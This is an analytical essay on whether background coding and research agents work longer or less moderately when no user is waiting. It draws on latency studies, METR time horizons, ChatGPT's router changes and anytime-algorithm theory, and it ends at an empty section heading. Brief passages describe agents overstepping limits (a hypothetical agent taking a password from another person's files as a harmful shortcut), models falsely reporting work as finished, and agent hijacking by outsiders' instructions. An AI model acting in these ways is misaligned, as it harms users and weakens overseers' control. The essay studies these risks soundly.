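# Background coding and research agents, and whether losing the waiting user removes a limit on AI agents

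## The waiting user as a possible limit on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task, for example by running code, searching the web or editing files. Coding agents write and repair software, and research agents find sources and write reports from them. At first, users typed a request and waited for the agent to finish, so a run had to end before they lost patience. Since 2025, more and more agents have run on cloud machines for minutes, hours or days with nobody waiting.

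The agents that people watched did rather little at a time and often came back for instructions. The waiting user may have been an important reason for that. If so, agents may start to behave differently simply because no one is waiting for them, but if the behaviour had other causes, moving agents to the cloud will change less than it seems to.

### What an agent does in one turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request. The message may contain a report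 of finished work or a question, and control then returns to the user.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works. In an example from the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the agent runs the tests, gets three failures, then reads the login file and the test file. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, says the agent usually then edits the code and runs the tests again to verify the repair. Once the tests pass, the model writes a line or two about the change and stops.

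The developer documentation counts every pass through the loop as a turn, while Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's message to the agent's final message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times turns similarly, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The wider sense is the useful one for a question about waiting, because a turn then ends when the user gets control back.

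In interactive use, a person waits for each turn to end. The programmer sees the three failures appear, notices that the agent has opened the wrong file, and presses a key to stop it or types a correction. A background agent, also called an asynchronous agent, works on the same request while the programmer does something else. It reports back later, often with a pull request, a proposed code change that a person can inspect and accept. According to an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for software engineers, companies have begun to use this path from written specification to pull request in production.

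An agent runs the same loop whether or not a user is waiting, and the documented rule for stopping is also the same. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that a turn started by a user's prompt stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. This rule has no time limit, so if a waiting user shortens the turn, it must be through the model's judgement of what counts as complete or through limits that people build around the loop.

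### Three clocks

People who say that an agent works "for five hours" may be using different measures of time. Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word). Many applications show tokens one by one as the model produces them, so this delay can be a second even when the whole answer takes half an hour. Running time is how long the agent works by the clock.

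The task horizon is different in kind, since it measures difficulty in human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Their organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty, and cautioned that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. METR has since corrected an error in its measurements and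 added stronger models, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its present set of tasks.

An agent may need far less than five hours for a task that takes a person five hours. Suppose the task is to make an existing program read a new file format. A contractor who has never seen the program might spend two hours reading its code, one hour on the format's documentation, an hour and a half writing and half an hour testing. The agent reads the same files almost as fast as the machine can load them. If the change is 500 lines of about 12 tokens each, and the model produces 50 tokens a second, the writing takes two minutes. With five rounds of tests at three minutes each and a total of ten minutes of reasoning between them, the agent finishes in under half an hour.

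Those are round numbers for illustration, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the same causes. In METR's tests, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer actions, often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

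An agent can also run for much longer than its task horizon. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them among a thousand workers. An agent that solved them one by one might run for days with a task horizon of only an hour. A long run is therefore poor evidence of great ability, and we can infer little from a long task horizon about how long anyone had to wait. The waiting person experiences only the time to first token and the running time. The relevant limit here is the latency limit, the longest delay that a user or product will accept before an answer.

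### Doing less than the agent could

Moderation, for an agent, means doing less than it could. An agent fixing three failing login tests could show moderation in four ways. It may work briefly, making one plausible edit and stopping without running the tests again. It may keep to a narrow scope, repairing the three failures but leaving the same bug in a neighboring file. It may ask the user a question, such as whether the code or the test is wrong. Or it may give up at an obstacle, such as a test database that needs a password it does not have, where a more persistent agent would build a substitute or search for the password. None of these is a fault in itself, since the programmer may want only the three failures fixed, and very few people want an agent to search for passwords.

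Agents often return to the user. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to request approval.

The word "could" in the definition matters because an agent that abandons a job it had no chance of finishing is weak, not moderate. An onlooker may not be able to tell the difference.

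Economics has an older pair of terms for a similar distinction, satisficing and maximizing. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options and can calculate which one he prefers most. Real people lack the information and computing power to do that. Simon said they satisfice instead, meaning they search until they find something good enough and then stop. Maximizing means continuing as long as any improvement remains.

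An agent asked to speed up a web page satisfices if it stops once the page loads in under a second. It maximizes if it keeps cutting milliseconds until none remain or the money runs out. How much work satisficing takes depends on the threshold. An agent whose threshold is "every test in this project passes" may satisfice and still run all night. Agents could therefore become much less moderate without any of them becoming maximizers, and a long run doesn't by itself show that an agent is maximizing.

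### The claim and its rival

One claim is that impatient users kept agents moderate, so agents nobody waits for will be less moderate. This is better treated as a question, since even its nearest advocate, Harrison Chase, holds only part of it. Chase runs LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE: Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*, a recorded conference talk, he observes that people who message a chat agent expect a quick reply or get bored and go to another website, so the agent calls one tool, maybe two, and answers. His "ambient" agents respond to events in the background, and their builders can add planning steps, reflection and many more tool calls. In LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2*, he writes that because users tolerate more delay from a background agent, it can do more work, and often do it more carefully. At the AI Engineer conference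 he described a change from systems that ideally answered within five seconds to agents that run for hours.

Chase designs and sells such products, and he supports his account of what they permit with experience rather than measurement. His account does not show that models learned to be brief from impatient users. He also thinks the user stays involved. In the talk where he discussed the tool calls, he said, "Ambient does not mean fully autonomous."

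If the stronger form of the claim is true, people have been relying on a safeguard that nobody designed. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks of agents grow with their autonomy. One of their examples is hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions lead an agent to send confidential information to a thief, who can then use it against other people. A person at the screen has at least some chance of noticing the hijacking.

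The rival claim, that moderation came from weak ability, training, permissions and cost, has a good deal of merit. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, lists technical limits on long runs: the model's working memory fills up, each new session starts blank, and models tend to report too often that they have finished. An article on UX Tigers, a site about interface design, adds breakdowns such as network faults and sudden limits on requests to outside services. Cost matters too, and Osmani warns that without a cap, an agent can spend a week's budget in an afternoon.

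Training also affects when agents stop. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a GPT model better than Claude Opus for extended autonomous work because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Nobody sits and watches this kind of work, so a user's impatience at the time cannot explain the difference between the models. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

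*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that a capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Claude Code has a manual mode that works this way, asking before file edits and commands. In newer versions, however, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Companies were loosening permissions while they moved agents into the background, so if an agent now works longer, either change may be the reason.

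Limited model ability does not fully explain how long agents work on their own. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump at each new model, and concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. The same study found some sign of impatience. Of the reasons users interrupted the agent, 17% fell under "slow, hanging, or excessive", compared with 32% for missing context or corrections. The 17% combines users who were tired of waiting with users whose agent was doing too much. A clean test would give one model the same task, permissions and budget, and vary only whether a user waits for the result.

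### Five links that can each fail

The claim is a chain of cause and effect, and it holds only if each of these steps does.

1. Patience is short. Users must have a low latency limit for agents as well as for web pages. This fails if a person who hands over an afternoon's chore is content to wait twenty minutes for it.

2. The demand for speed reaches the model. A company can please impatient users without reducing the work at all, for example with progress messages or faster machines. Anthropic released a fast mode for its model Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Impatience makes an agent more moderate only if someone also cuts its tool calls, turns down its effort setting (a control that makes a model reason and act more or less before it answers) or trains it to be brief.

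3. Background work removes the demand. A cap on tool calls in a chat product disappears when the agent runs elsewhere. A habit from training does not, because the same model runs in both places. This puts some strain on the claim as a whole: the deeper the demand for speed has gone into the model, the less a change of setting will take it out again.

4. Nothing else takes its place. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, wants background agents to notify their users, ask them questions and submit risky actions for review. His own email assistant may draft a message to someone outside, but he approves it before it goes. Budgets can also end a run that no person is watching.

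5. Behaviour then becomes less moderate. The four forms need not move together. An agent might run for six hours and still keep strictly to the three failing tests. Returning to the user may be the form that changes most, because a question costs little when the programmer is at the screen, while an agent that asks one at two in the morning may stand idle until breakfast.

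## How long people will wait for a computer or a chatbot

The claim that waiting users limit AI agents starts from their impatience. Software designers had put numbers on that impatience long before there were chatbots. Nielsen (2023), in *The Need for Speed in AI*, repeats three limits that he published in his 1993 book *Usability Engineering* and based roughly on Robert Miller's 1968 recommendations. A response within 0.1 seconds feels like the user's own doing, as when you press the A key and an A appears. If the response takes up to 1 second, people notice the delay but keep their train of thought and go on trying things. Up to about 10 seconds, they may dislike the wait, but they can hold their goal and their next step in short-term memory. After that, they start thinking about something else and have to find their place again when the computer is done.

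Nielsen had this problem himself with an image generator that took about 90 seconds per run. He was adjusting its settings to get a picture of a happy user, and between runs he forgot exactly what he had changed.

He expects the limits to last because they come from the speed of signals in the body and how the brain copes with it. That is plausible for the 0.1-second limit. It seems less likely that biology alone sets the 10-second limit, since how long people concentrate on a still screen must depend partly on what they expect and what else they could be doing. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, treat the 1-second and 10-second marks as approximate regions rather than exact cutoffs. The older research they review gives several reasons. Dragging an object across a screen needs a response within about 0.2 seconds,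 while people tolerate modest pauses in conversation. People used to instant web searches notice delays above about 1 second and prefer the faster of two pages even when the content is identical. A short message explaining a delay can also raise trust in the system.

A bigger problem with using the 10-second limit to explain how long agents work is that it marks when people lose concentration, which may be well before they give up. Someone who opens another window after 11 seconds and comes back at 40 seconds has lost their train of thought but has still accepted the wait. In 2023, Nielsen was already listing asynchronous operation among his remedies for slow AI tools.

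### Delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the results of 240 who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person did three tasks with a chatbot's help. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for an online platform for teachers. The others did advice tasks, such as finding what a memo about a promotion and a rival job offer had overlooked.

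All participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o through an imitation of the usual chat window. The program started each answer 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the participant sent the prompt, then showed the text at a fixed 25 tokens a second. Each participant had the same delay throughout and saw only a pulsing cursor during the wait. To keep the three groups distinct, the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than a fifth longer than intended.

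The length of the delay had no significant effect on how many prompts participants sent, which averaged 6.2 in the creation tasks and 5.1 in the advice tasks. Participants also copied and pasted the answers about as often regardless of the delay.

Participants rated the answers as more thoughtful after the longer delays, contrary to what the old limits would suggest. On a seven-point scale, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9 seconds, while the rating after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. These differences are small, and all three groups rated the answers highly. Reported trust, frustration and effort did not change significantly with the delay.

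Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45% thought it hardly mattered, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, although the program was only holding back finished text. People seem to interpret a machine's pauses as they interpret each other's. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a study of a chatbot that paused to suit the conversation, participants also interpreted silence as effort and care, and sometimes found rapid replies superficial.

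Some people in the 20-second group did lose patience. One wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Another was annoyed by the delay and tried to send fewer prompts, and a third packed as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid a follow-up. Only 12 participants described changing their prompts in this way, 7 of them in the 20-second group, so this is weak evidence. But if many users responded to long waits by asking for more at once, slow answers would make each turn longer, which is the opposite of what the claim about impatience implies.

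The experiment leaves out most of what matters for agents. The longest delay was 20 seconds, before the first word of the reply, so the experiment did not test whether people would wait through ten minutes of work. Participants earned $4 for completing the study and did not come to the chatbot on their own. The analysis covers only people who finished the survey, so it misses anyone who left out of impatience. Tan and colleagues point out that people with real deadlines might be less tolerant.

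### Progress updates during longer tasks

In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat longer waits, the kind an agent causes by working through several steps. Their 45 participants, recruited from a car company, sat in a mock-up of a car and gave spoken requests to an assistant. In the longer task, the assistant had to navigate to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. This took 45 seconds, including the time it needed to speak its answer. A simpler request, for a route to work with a stop at a McDonald's, took 26 seconds.

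Every participant tried two versions of the assistant. One acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had the whole answer. The other reported a step or a result about every five seconds, such as finding Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. Both versions took the same total time.

Participants then rated the assistant's speed from 1 to 7. The silent version scored 4.10 on the 26-second task and 3.62 on the 45-second task, while the version with updates scored 5.19 and 4.97, so 45 seconds with updates felt faster than 26 seconds of silence. With updates, participants also trusted the assistant a little more and felt less frustrated. The updates helped most on the long task when participants had nothing else to do. The advantage was smaller when they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane, perhaps because having another task made them less aware of waiting.

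The assistant in this study was a script with fixed timings, and participants rated how fast it seemed but could not give up waiting. Still, the result is evidence that progress messages can make a wait easier to bear without reducing the work the assistant does.

Progress updates probably stop helping once a wait is long enough. Kirmayr and colleagues expect their advice to hold for tasks that take from several seconds to about a minute. They doubt that it extends to tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which can work for half an hour, because a stream of updates over that time would overwhelm people. They think tasks this long naturally move into the background, but they don't say how long a task must be before that happens.

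### ChatGPT's router

ChatGPT's users, unlike the participants in these studies, can leave whenever they like. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* describes it as a single system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. A reasoning model can take minutes to answer because it works through the problem at length first.

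Before the router, users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. Willison (2025) quotes a post of 10 August in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the share of users who used a reasoning model each day. It had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that this revealed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. The earlier figures don't prove that users were impatient, because many may not have known that the menu offered anything better.

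On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5-a-month Go plan. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a different account from WIRED. A source familiar with the situation told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes over complex questions. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

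If the source was right, this is the nearest thing we have to evidence on whether people who have to wait come back less often, a question the laboratory studies leave out. The evidence is thin, because the source is unnamed and The Decoder gives no figure for the size of the loss and no comparison with similar users who kept the fast model. Users also had other reasons to be annoyed with ChatGPT that autumn. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes earlier complaints from frequent users about GPT-5's lack of personality and about having a machine choose the model for them.

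The Gizmodo article also offers a rival explanation for the change: reasoning models cost more to run, and OpenAI was already spending a great deal of money. Altman had raised the problem within days of the launch, when he said that higher limits on the use of reasoning models would require "capacity trade-offs" elsewhere, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025).

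The cost explanation fits especially well with OpenAI's decision to keep the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, whose fees help pay for the extra computing. Impatience could produce the same division if people with hard questions are more likely to subscribe and less likely to mind a delay. Both motives may well have played a part. A company has reason to avoid slow answers both because they cost more and because they drive people away, so we can't tell from the decision alone how much each motive counted.

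The changes OpenAI made for people who did use the reasoning model are a little more informative. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on its Standard and Light settings in January 2026 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard in February after further testing. It had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, which it later restored. Shorter thinking also saves money, so cost could explain these cuts too. But OpenAI gave speed as its reason, said it was running experiments to balance speed against quality, and kept the long setting for those who wanted it.

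OpenAI has since given users more control over the wait. With GPT-5.5, people could turn automatic switching on or off in the model menu, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* reports that with GPT-5.6, paying users got an effort slider, and OpenAI announced a "Think" button for free users that makes their smaller model reason for longer. The Decoder doubts that more controls will help, because users largely ignored the old menu.

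### Which uses have a short limit

People tolerate the least delay when they cannot carry on without the response. Typing and dragging need a response within a fraction of a second, and web searchers begin to notice a delay after about one second. In everyday chat, people will wait longer than the old limits suggest. Paid participants waited 20 seconds for the first word and hardly changed their behaviour, though if WIRED's source is right, ordinary users will not wait minutes. People will probably wait most of a minute for a spoken assistant if it reports its progress.

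People accept much longer waits when they have chosen them and expect a better answer. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a slow reasoning model, in June 2025, it recommended the model for hard questions where "waiting a few minutes is worth the tradeoff". This was the seller's advice, but only paid users had access to the model, and they had to select it themselves. Hardly anyone would watch a screen for half an hour while a research report is produced, and nobody needs to, because the report is just as useful when they come back to it later.

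Companies are also working to shorten the wait for a chat answer. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let GPT-6 start its answer in ChatGPT while it is still thinking or using tools, then add to the answer as it finds more. The user can start reading earlier, so the time to first token falls even if the total running time does not.

How long people will wait for a coding agent depends partly on the task. A programmer who watches an agent repair three failing login tests has a theory about the bug and wants to know soon whether it is right. Some programmers interrupt a slow agent for this reason. But the same programmer may be content to wait until the afternoon for a dull chore, such as updating the documentation of an old program. OpenAI also sells speed to people who use agents. Its $500-a-month plan, introduced in September 2026, is the only one of its Pro plans that includes a faster version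 of GPT-6 Astra for its coding and office agents. The plan also has the largest usage allowance, so its price doesn't show what speed alone is worth.

So the first link in the claim holds for some uses of AI but not others, depending less on the number of minutes than on whether the person has anything else to do. Nielsen's account of attention also suggests that if a programmer loses focus after about ten seconds and turns to other work, the wait has already done most of its damage to their concentration. Whether the agent then takes five minutes or fifteen may matter little to them, unless they need the result before they can go on.

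## Why a cost of waiting makes an agent stop sooner

A programmer loses working time every minute they sit idle waiting for an agent, but may lose almost nothing if they turn to other work. In the 1980s, AI researchers worked out how a machine should allow for such losses, with robots and medical computers in mind. In 1987, Horvitz argued in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that a theory of rational choice must account for the time and computation that reasoning uses. He credited the idea to I. J. Good, who had distinguished type I rationality, which follows decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, from type II rationality, which takes those resources into account.

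### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must sort each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot studies an object, the more likely it is to classify it correctly, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone past.

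A program that needs a fixed time to produce its answer gives no answer if it is stopped before then. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that a robot could interrupt at any moment and still get an answer, which would be better the longer they ran. They called these anytime algorithms. They also described several ways answers can improve with time. With diminishing returns, each extra second helps less than the one before. With one-shot improvement, the work is worth nothing until it is finished, and more time adds nothing afterwards.

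Coding tasks can follow either pattern. Speeding up a web page usually has diminishing returns, because the agent removes the worst delays first. Repairing a failing login test is closer to one-shot improvement, since the test either passes or fails. If a user interrupts an agent halfway through a rewrite, the program may not run at all, which leaves the user worse off than before the agent started.

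### The value of further computing

Horvitz split the value of computing into the worth of the answer and the cost of getting it, which includes the cost of delay. Computing further is worthwhile if it adds more to the answer's worth than to the cost. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman turned this into a rule for when to stop.

In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated lung failure would put her at risk of cardiac arrest, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and perhaps pneumonia. The right choice depends on whether the probability of lung failure is above a certain threshold. The computer calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability and narrows the gap between them as it works. In a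 typical test, the gap halved about every 36 seconds.

The estimate could cross the treatment threshold well before the calculation was complete. After that, a more exact figure may be unlikely to change the treatment, while the woman goes on struggling to breathe. Horvitz and colleagues said the computer should stop and act once further computing would do more harm than good, however long it lasted. Russell and Wefald applied similar reasoning to game-playing programs, which must decide whether to search further ahead or make a move.

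If returns diminish steadily, an agent can simply stop when the next minute would add less than it costs, because later minutes will add even less. This rule goes wrong when progress stalls and then resumes. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, tested it on the problem of finding the shortest tour through 50 to 90 cities. One program kept improving the tour, and another predicted the first one's progress and decided when to interrupt it. When the second program looked only one step ahead, it lost between 14% and 37% of the achievable value on average. When it looked for the best stopping point anywhere ahead, it lost less than 2%. The difference was only about 5% on a set of scheduling problems, so the benefit of looking further ahead depends on the task.

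Such stalls are common in debugging. An agent may work on a bug for ten minutes without visible progress and then find the cause. If someone is waiting, it may be sensible to give up before then, but the delay matters little when the agent runs in the background.

An agent also can't be sure how its own work will improve. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) treats stopping as a planning problem under uncertainty. Its method relies on a record of how a program usually improves, and Svegliato and colleagues note that building one often takes more than a thousand solved examples. No such record exists for one particular company's login page. Judging when to stop takes effort too. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) examines how to divide computing between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it.

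In today's coding agents, the language model normally judges when it has done enough, without running these calculations. The theory is still a useful standard for that judgement, and it is also useful to the people who set limits on agents or train them.

### An example with invented prices

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a web page, and after t minutes the agent's work is worth 10·ln(1+t) dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. I invented all the prices here. The first minute of work is worth $6.93, the second $4.05 and the fifth $1.82. The value keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Real anytime algorithms also tend to have diminishing returns, and Svegliato and colleagues say that many logarithmic curves predict their progress well.

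The developer's time costs $100 an hour, or about $1.67 a minute, and she does nothing else while she waits. Computing costs another $0.10 a minute, for a total of $1.77. After t minutes, the agent is adding value at a rate of 10/(1+t) dollars a minute. It should stop when this rate falls to c, the cost of a minute, which happens at t = 10/c − 1. With c at $1.77, the best stopping time is about 4.7 minutes. If the developer does something else and loses nothing by the delay, c is only $0.10 and the best stopping time is 99 minutes.

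| Running time | Value of the work | Net value, developer waiting | Net value, nobody waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $1.54 | $1.25 | $1.52 |
| 1 minute | $6.93 | $5.16 | $6.83 |
| 4.7 minutes | $17.40 | $9.10 | $16.93 |
| 30 minutes | $34.34 | −$18.66 | $31.34 |
| 99 minutes | $46.05 | −$128.85 | $36.15 |
| 4 hours | $54.85 | −$369.15 | $30.85 |

A strict deadline of 10 seconds, the old limit for holding a user's attention, would be much worse for the developer than paying for her own wait. She would get $1.54 worth of work, while waiting five minutes would get her more than ten times as much.

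Removing the cost of waiting makes the run 21 times as long, but the price of computing still limits it. After nearly eleven hours, the computing would have cost as much as the work was worth. Halving the price of computing would roughly double the best running time. A company that stopped the agent after an hour instead of 99 minutes would lose only about a dollar, so a cap on spending could be a cheap precaution.

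Subscriptions usually come with an allowance, so a developer who uses hers up on one web page can't spend it on another job. The formula should therefore count the value of that other job as the cost of the extra minute. An extra minute may add nothing to the bill, so a formula that counted only the bill would have no stopping point. Dean and Boddy's robot has a similar problem, because one processor has to deal with several objects on the belt. It should give each moment to the object for which that moment adds most.

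The waiting cost matters less for important work. If the page were worth ten times as much, the best run would last about 56 minutes even with the developer waiting. The cost also matters less if she can do some of her other work in the meantime. If the wait wastes only a quarter of her time, the best run of the original job is about 18 minutes. If the main harm is a broken train of thought, which a longer wait hardly makes worse, that is a reason not to start the job rather than to stop it sooner.

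Someone usually also has to read what the agent produces. Suppose each minute of the agent's work adds six seconds of reading for the developer. That adds about $0.17 to the cost of each minute and reduces the best length for a background run from 99 minutes to about 37, so her time still limits the agent even though she is no longer waiting for it.

The result is different for one-shot work. Suppose a repair is worth $40 and takes the agent 30 minutes, with nothing useful before the end. If the developer has to wait, the repair costs $53 and isn't worth requesting. In the background it costs $3 and is worth requesting. The agent would take 30 minutes in both cases. So when people start using background agents, average running times can rise because they hand over longer jobs, even if the agents behave as they did before.

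### Satisficing and maximizing net value

The agent in the example maximizes the value of the work minus its cost. It stopped after 4.7 minutes, with the page still improving, because more work would have added more cost than value. Someone who saw it stop would probably mistake it for a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough page.

Horvitz thought satisficing was a poor substitute for this kind of calculation. Simple rules for finding a good enough answer may fall far short of a more careful analysis, especially when the stakes are high. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, also prefer to define bounded rationality as an optimization problem with limits on knowledge and computing.

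Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder (2020) calls it resource rationality, meaning using strategies that make the best of the mind's limited resources. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) takes its standard from AI, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine. A shortcut that looks like a mistake may therefore be a sensible use of a slow brain. Lieder and Griffiths note that if a person's limitations change enough, researchers may have to work out the best strategy again.

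We can tell a satisficing agent from one that maximizes net value by seeing how long each works when its user stops waiting. Suppose the satisficer stops when its work is worth $17.40. While the developer waits, both agents stop after about 4.7 minutes, so we can't tell them apart by watching interactive use. In the background, the satisficer still stops after about 4.7 minutes because its threshold is the same, while the maximizer works for 99 minutes.

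### Deadlines, costs and habits

Impatience can make an agent stop sooner in three ways. A product can impose a deadline, the agent or its user can weigh the cost of waiting, or training can give the agent a habit of stopping early. These have similar effects while the user is waiting, but not all of them disappear when the user leaves.

A deadline ends the work at a fixed time, whatever another minute would be worth. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish contract algorithms, which need to know their total running time in advance, from interruptible ones, which can give an answer whenever someone asks. An agent that knows it has ten seconds can choose a quick method, such as making one likely edit to the login file. If it doesn't know, it may spend the ten seconds reading and have nothing to hand over. One remedy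 Bernstein and colleagues describe is to run a contract algorithm repeatedly, with more time on each run. A coding agent could similarly make a quick repair first and a more thorough one afterwards.

Weighing the cost of waiting produces a more gradual change, in which the best running time grows as the developer finds more to do during the wait. Choosing that time requires knowing whether she is waiting. A developer who decides how long to let an agent run knows this, but the agent may be unable to tell whether she is watching the screen or has gone to lunch. Without that information, the agent can't adjust, even if its judgement is otherwise good.

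Limits on an agent's work are hardest to remove when they have become habits, such as learned rules or ready-made defaults. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, showed that a program can calculate the best rule for monitoring a task if it has an explicit model of the task's running time, its costs and the payoff for meeting the deadline. Without such a model, it can learn the same rule from experience. Horvitz also suggested computing answers to common or urgent problems in advance, because under severe time pressure a ready-made default may be more useful than a new calculation.

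A learned rule or stored default reflects the conditions in which it was made. Suppose developers train an agent while most users are waiting, and it learns to stop after about five minutes. If they then move it to the background without retraining it, it may still stop after five minutes, and in the example it would earn about $17 when it could have earned $36. Cursor's complaint that Claude Opus stopped early during long autonomous work would fit a habit like this, but there is no evidence that impatient users caused the early stopping.

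The loss gives the company a reason to train the habit away. A habit can outlast the deadline that produced it, but probably not for long once long runs are an important part of the business. Training it away would be a deliberate change to the model, and could also affect how it behaves in interactive use.

### Longer runs and harmful shortcuts

The formula gives a time to stop but doesn't cover what the agent does until then. A longer run doesn't necessarily widen the scope of the work. An agent could spend all 99 minutes on the one slow page, measuring each change and undoing those that don't help. But a longer run gives the agent more chances to meet an obstacle and take a harmful shortcut around it, such as taking a password from another person's files when nobody gave it the one it needs.

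Suppose the chance of a harmful shortcut is 1% in each hour of work, which is also a number I made up. The chance of at least one in h hours is then 1 − 0.99^h. That comes to 0.08% for a 4.7-minute run, 1.6% for a 99-minute run and 21% for a run that lasts a full day.

Short turns don't make an hour of work safer by themselves. If the developer sends the agent back to work 20 times, for 99 minutes in total, the chance is still 1.6%. Short turns help because she can look at the work in between. She might notice that the agent has a password it should not have, or she might just type "continue".

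The chance of a shortcut is unlikely to stay the same from hour to hour, and over a day this makes a large difference. Perhaps only one job in ten has a dangerous obstacle, and in those jobs the chance of a bad shortcut is 10% an hour. The average chance in the first hour is still 1%, but most of the dangerous jobs go wrong early and the other nine in ten never do. The chance for a job picked at random is then about 9% after a day, less than half the 21% that a constant chance gives. The danger could also grow as the agent runs out of legitimate things to try. If the chance begins at 1% and rises by a tenth every hour, the total over a day is about 60%. For a 99-minute run, all three assumptions give a chance of 1.6% or 1.7%, so the choice between them hardly matters until runs become much longer.

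An obstacle does harm only if the agent responds badly to it. The 1% could mean that an agent meets a serious obstacle once every ten hours and takes a harmful shortcut one time in ten. If training doubled its chance of taking the shortcut, the risk in a 99-minute run would rise from 1.6% to 3.3%. If the agent always returned to its user when blocked, the risk of a harmful shortcut would be zero however long the run lasted, though it could still make other mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file by accident.

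The agent in the example also has no good reason to force its way past. It runs for 99 minutes because the developer loses nothing from the delay. She also loses nothing if it stops at two in the morning with a question and waits until breakfast for her answer, and it uses almost no computing while it waits. Delay matters only if she needs the finished page by morning. She is then waiting for the agent even though she is asleep, and it has a reason to carry on without asking her.

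## How the demand for speed reaches the model

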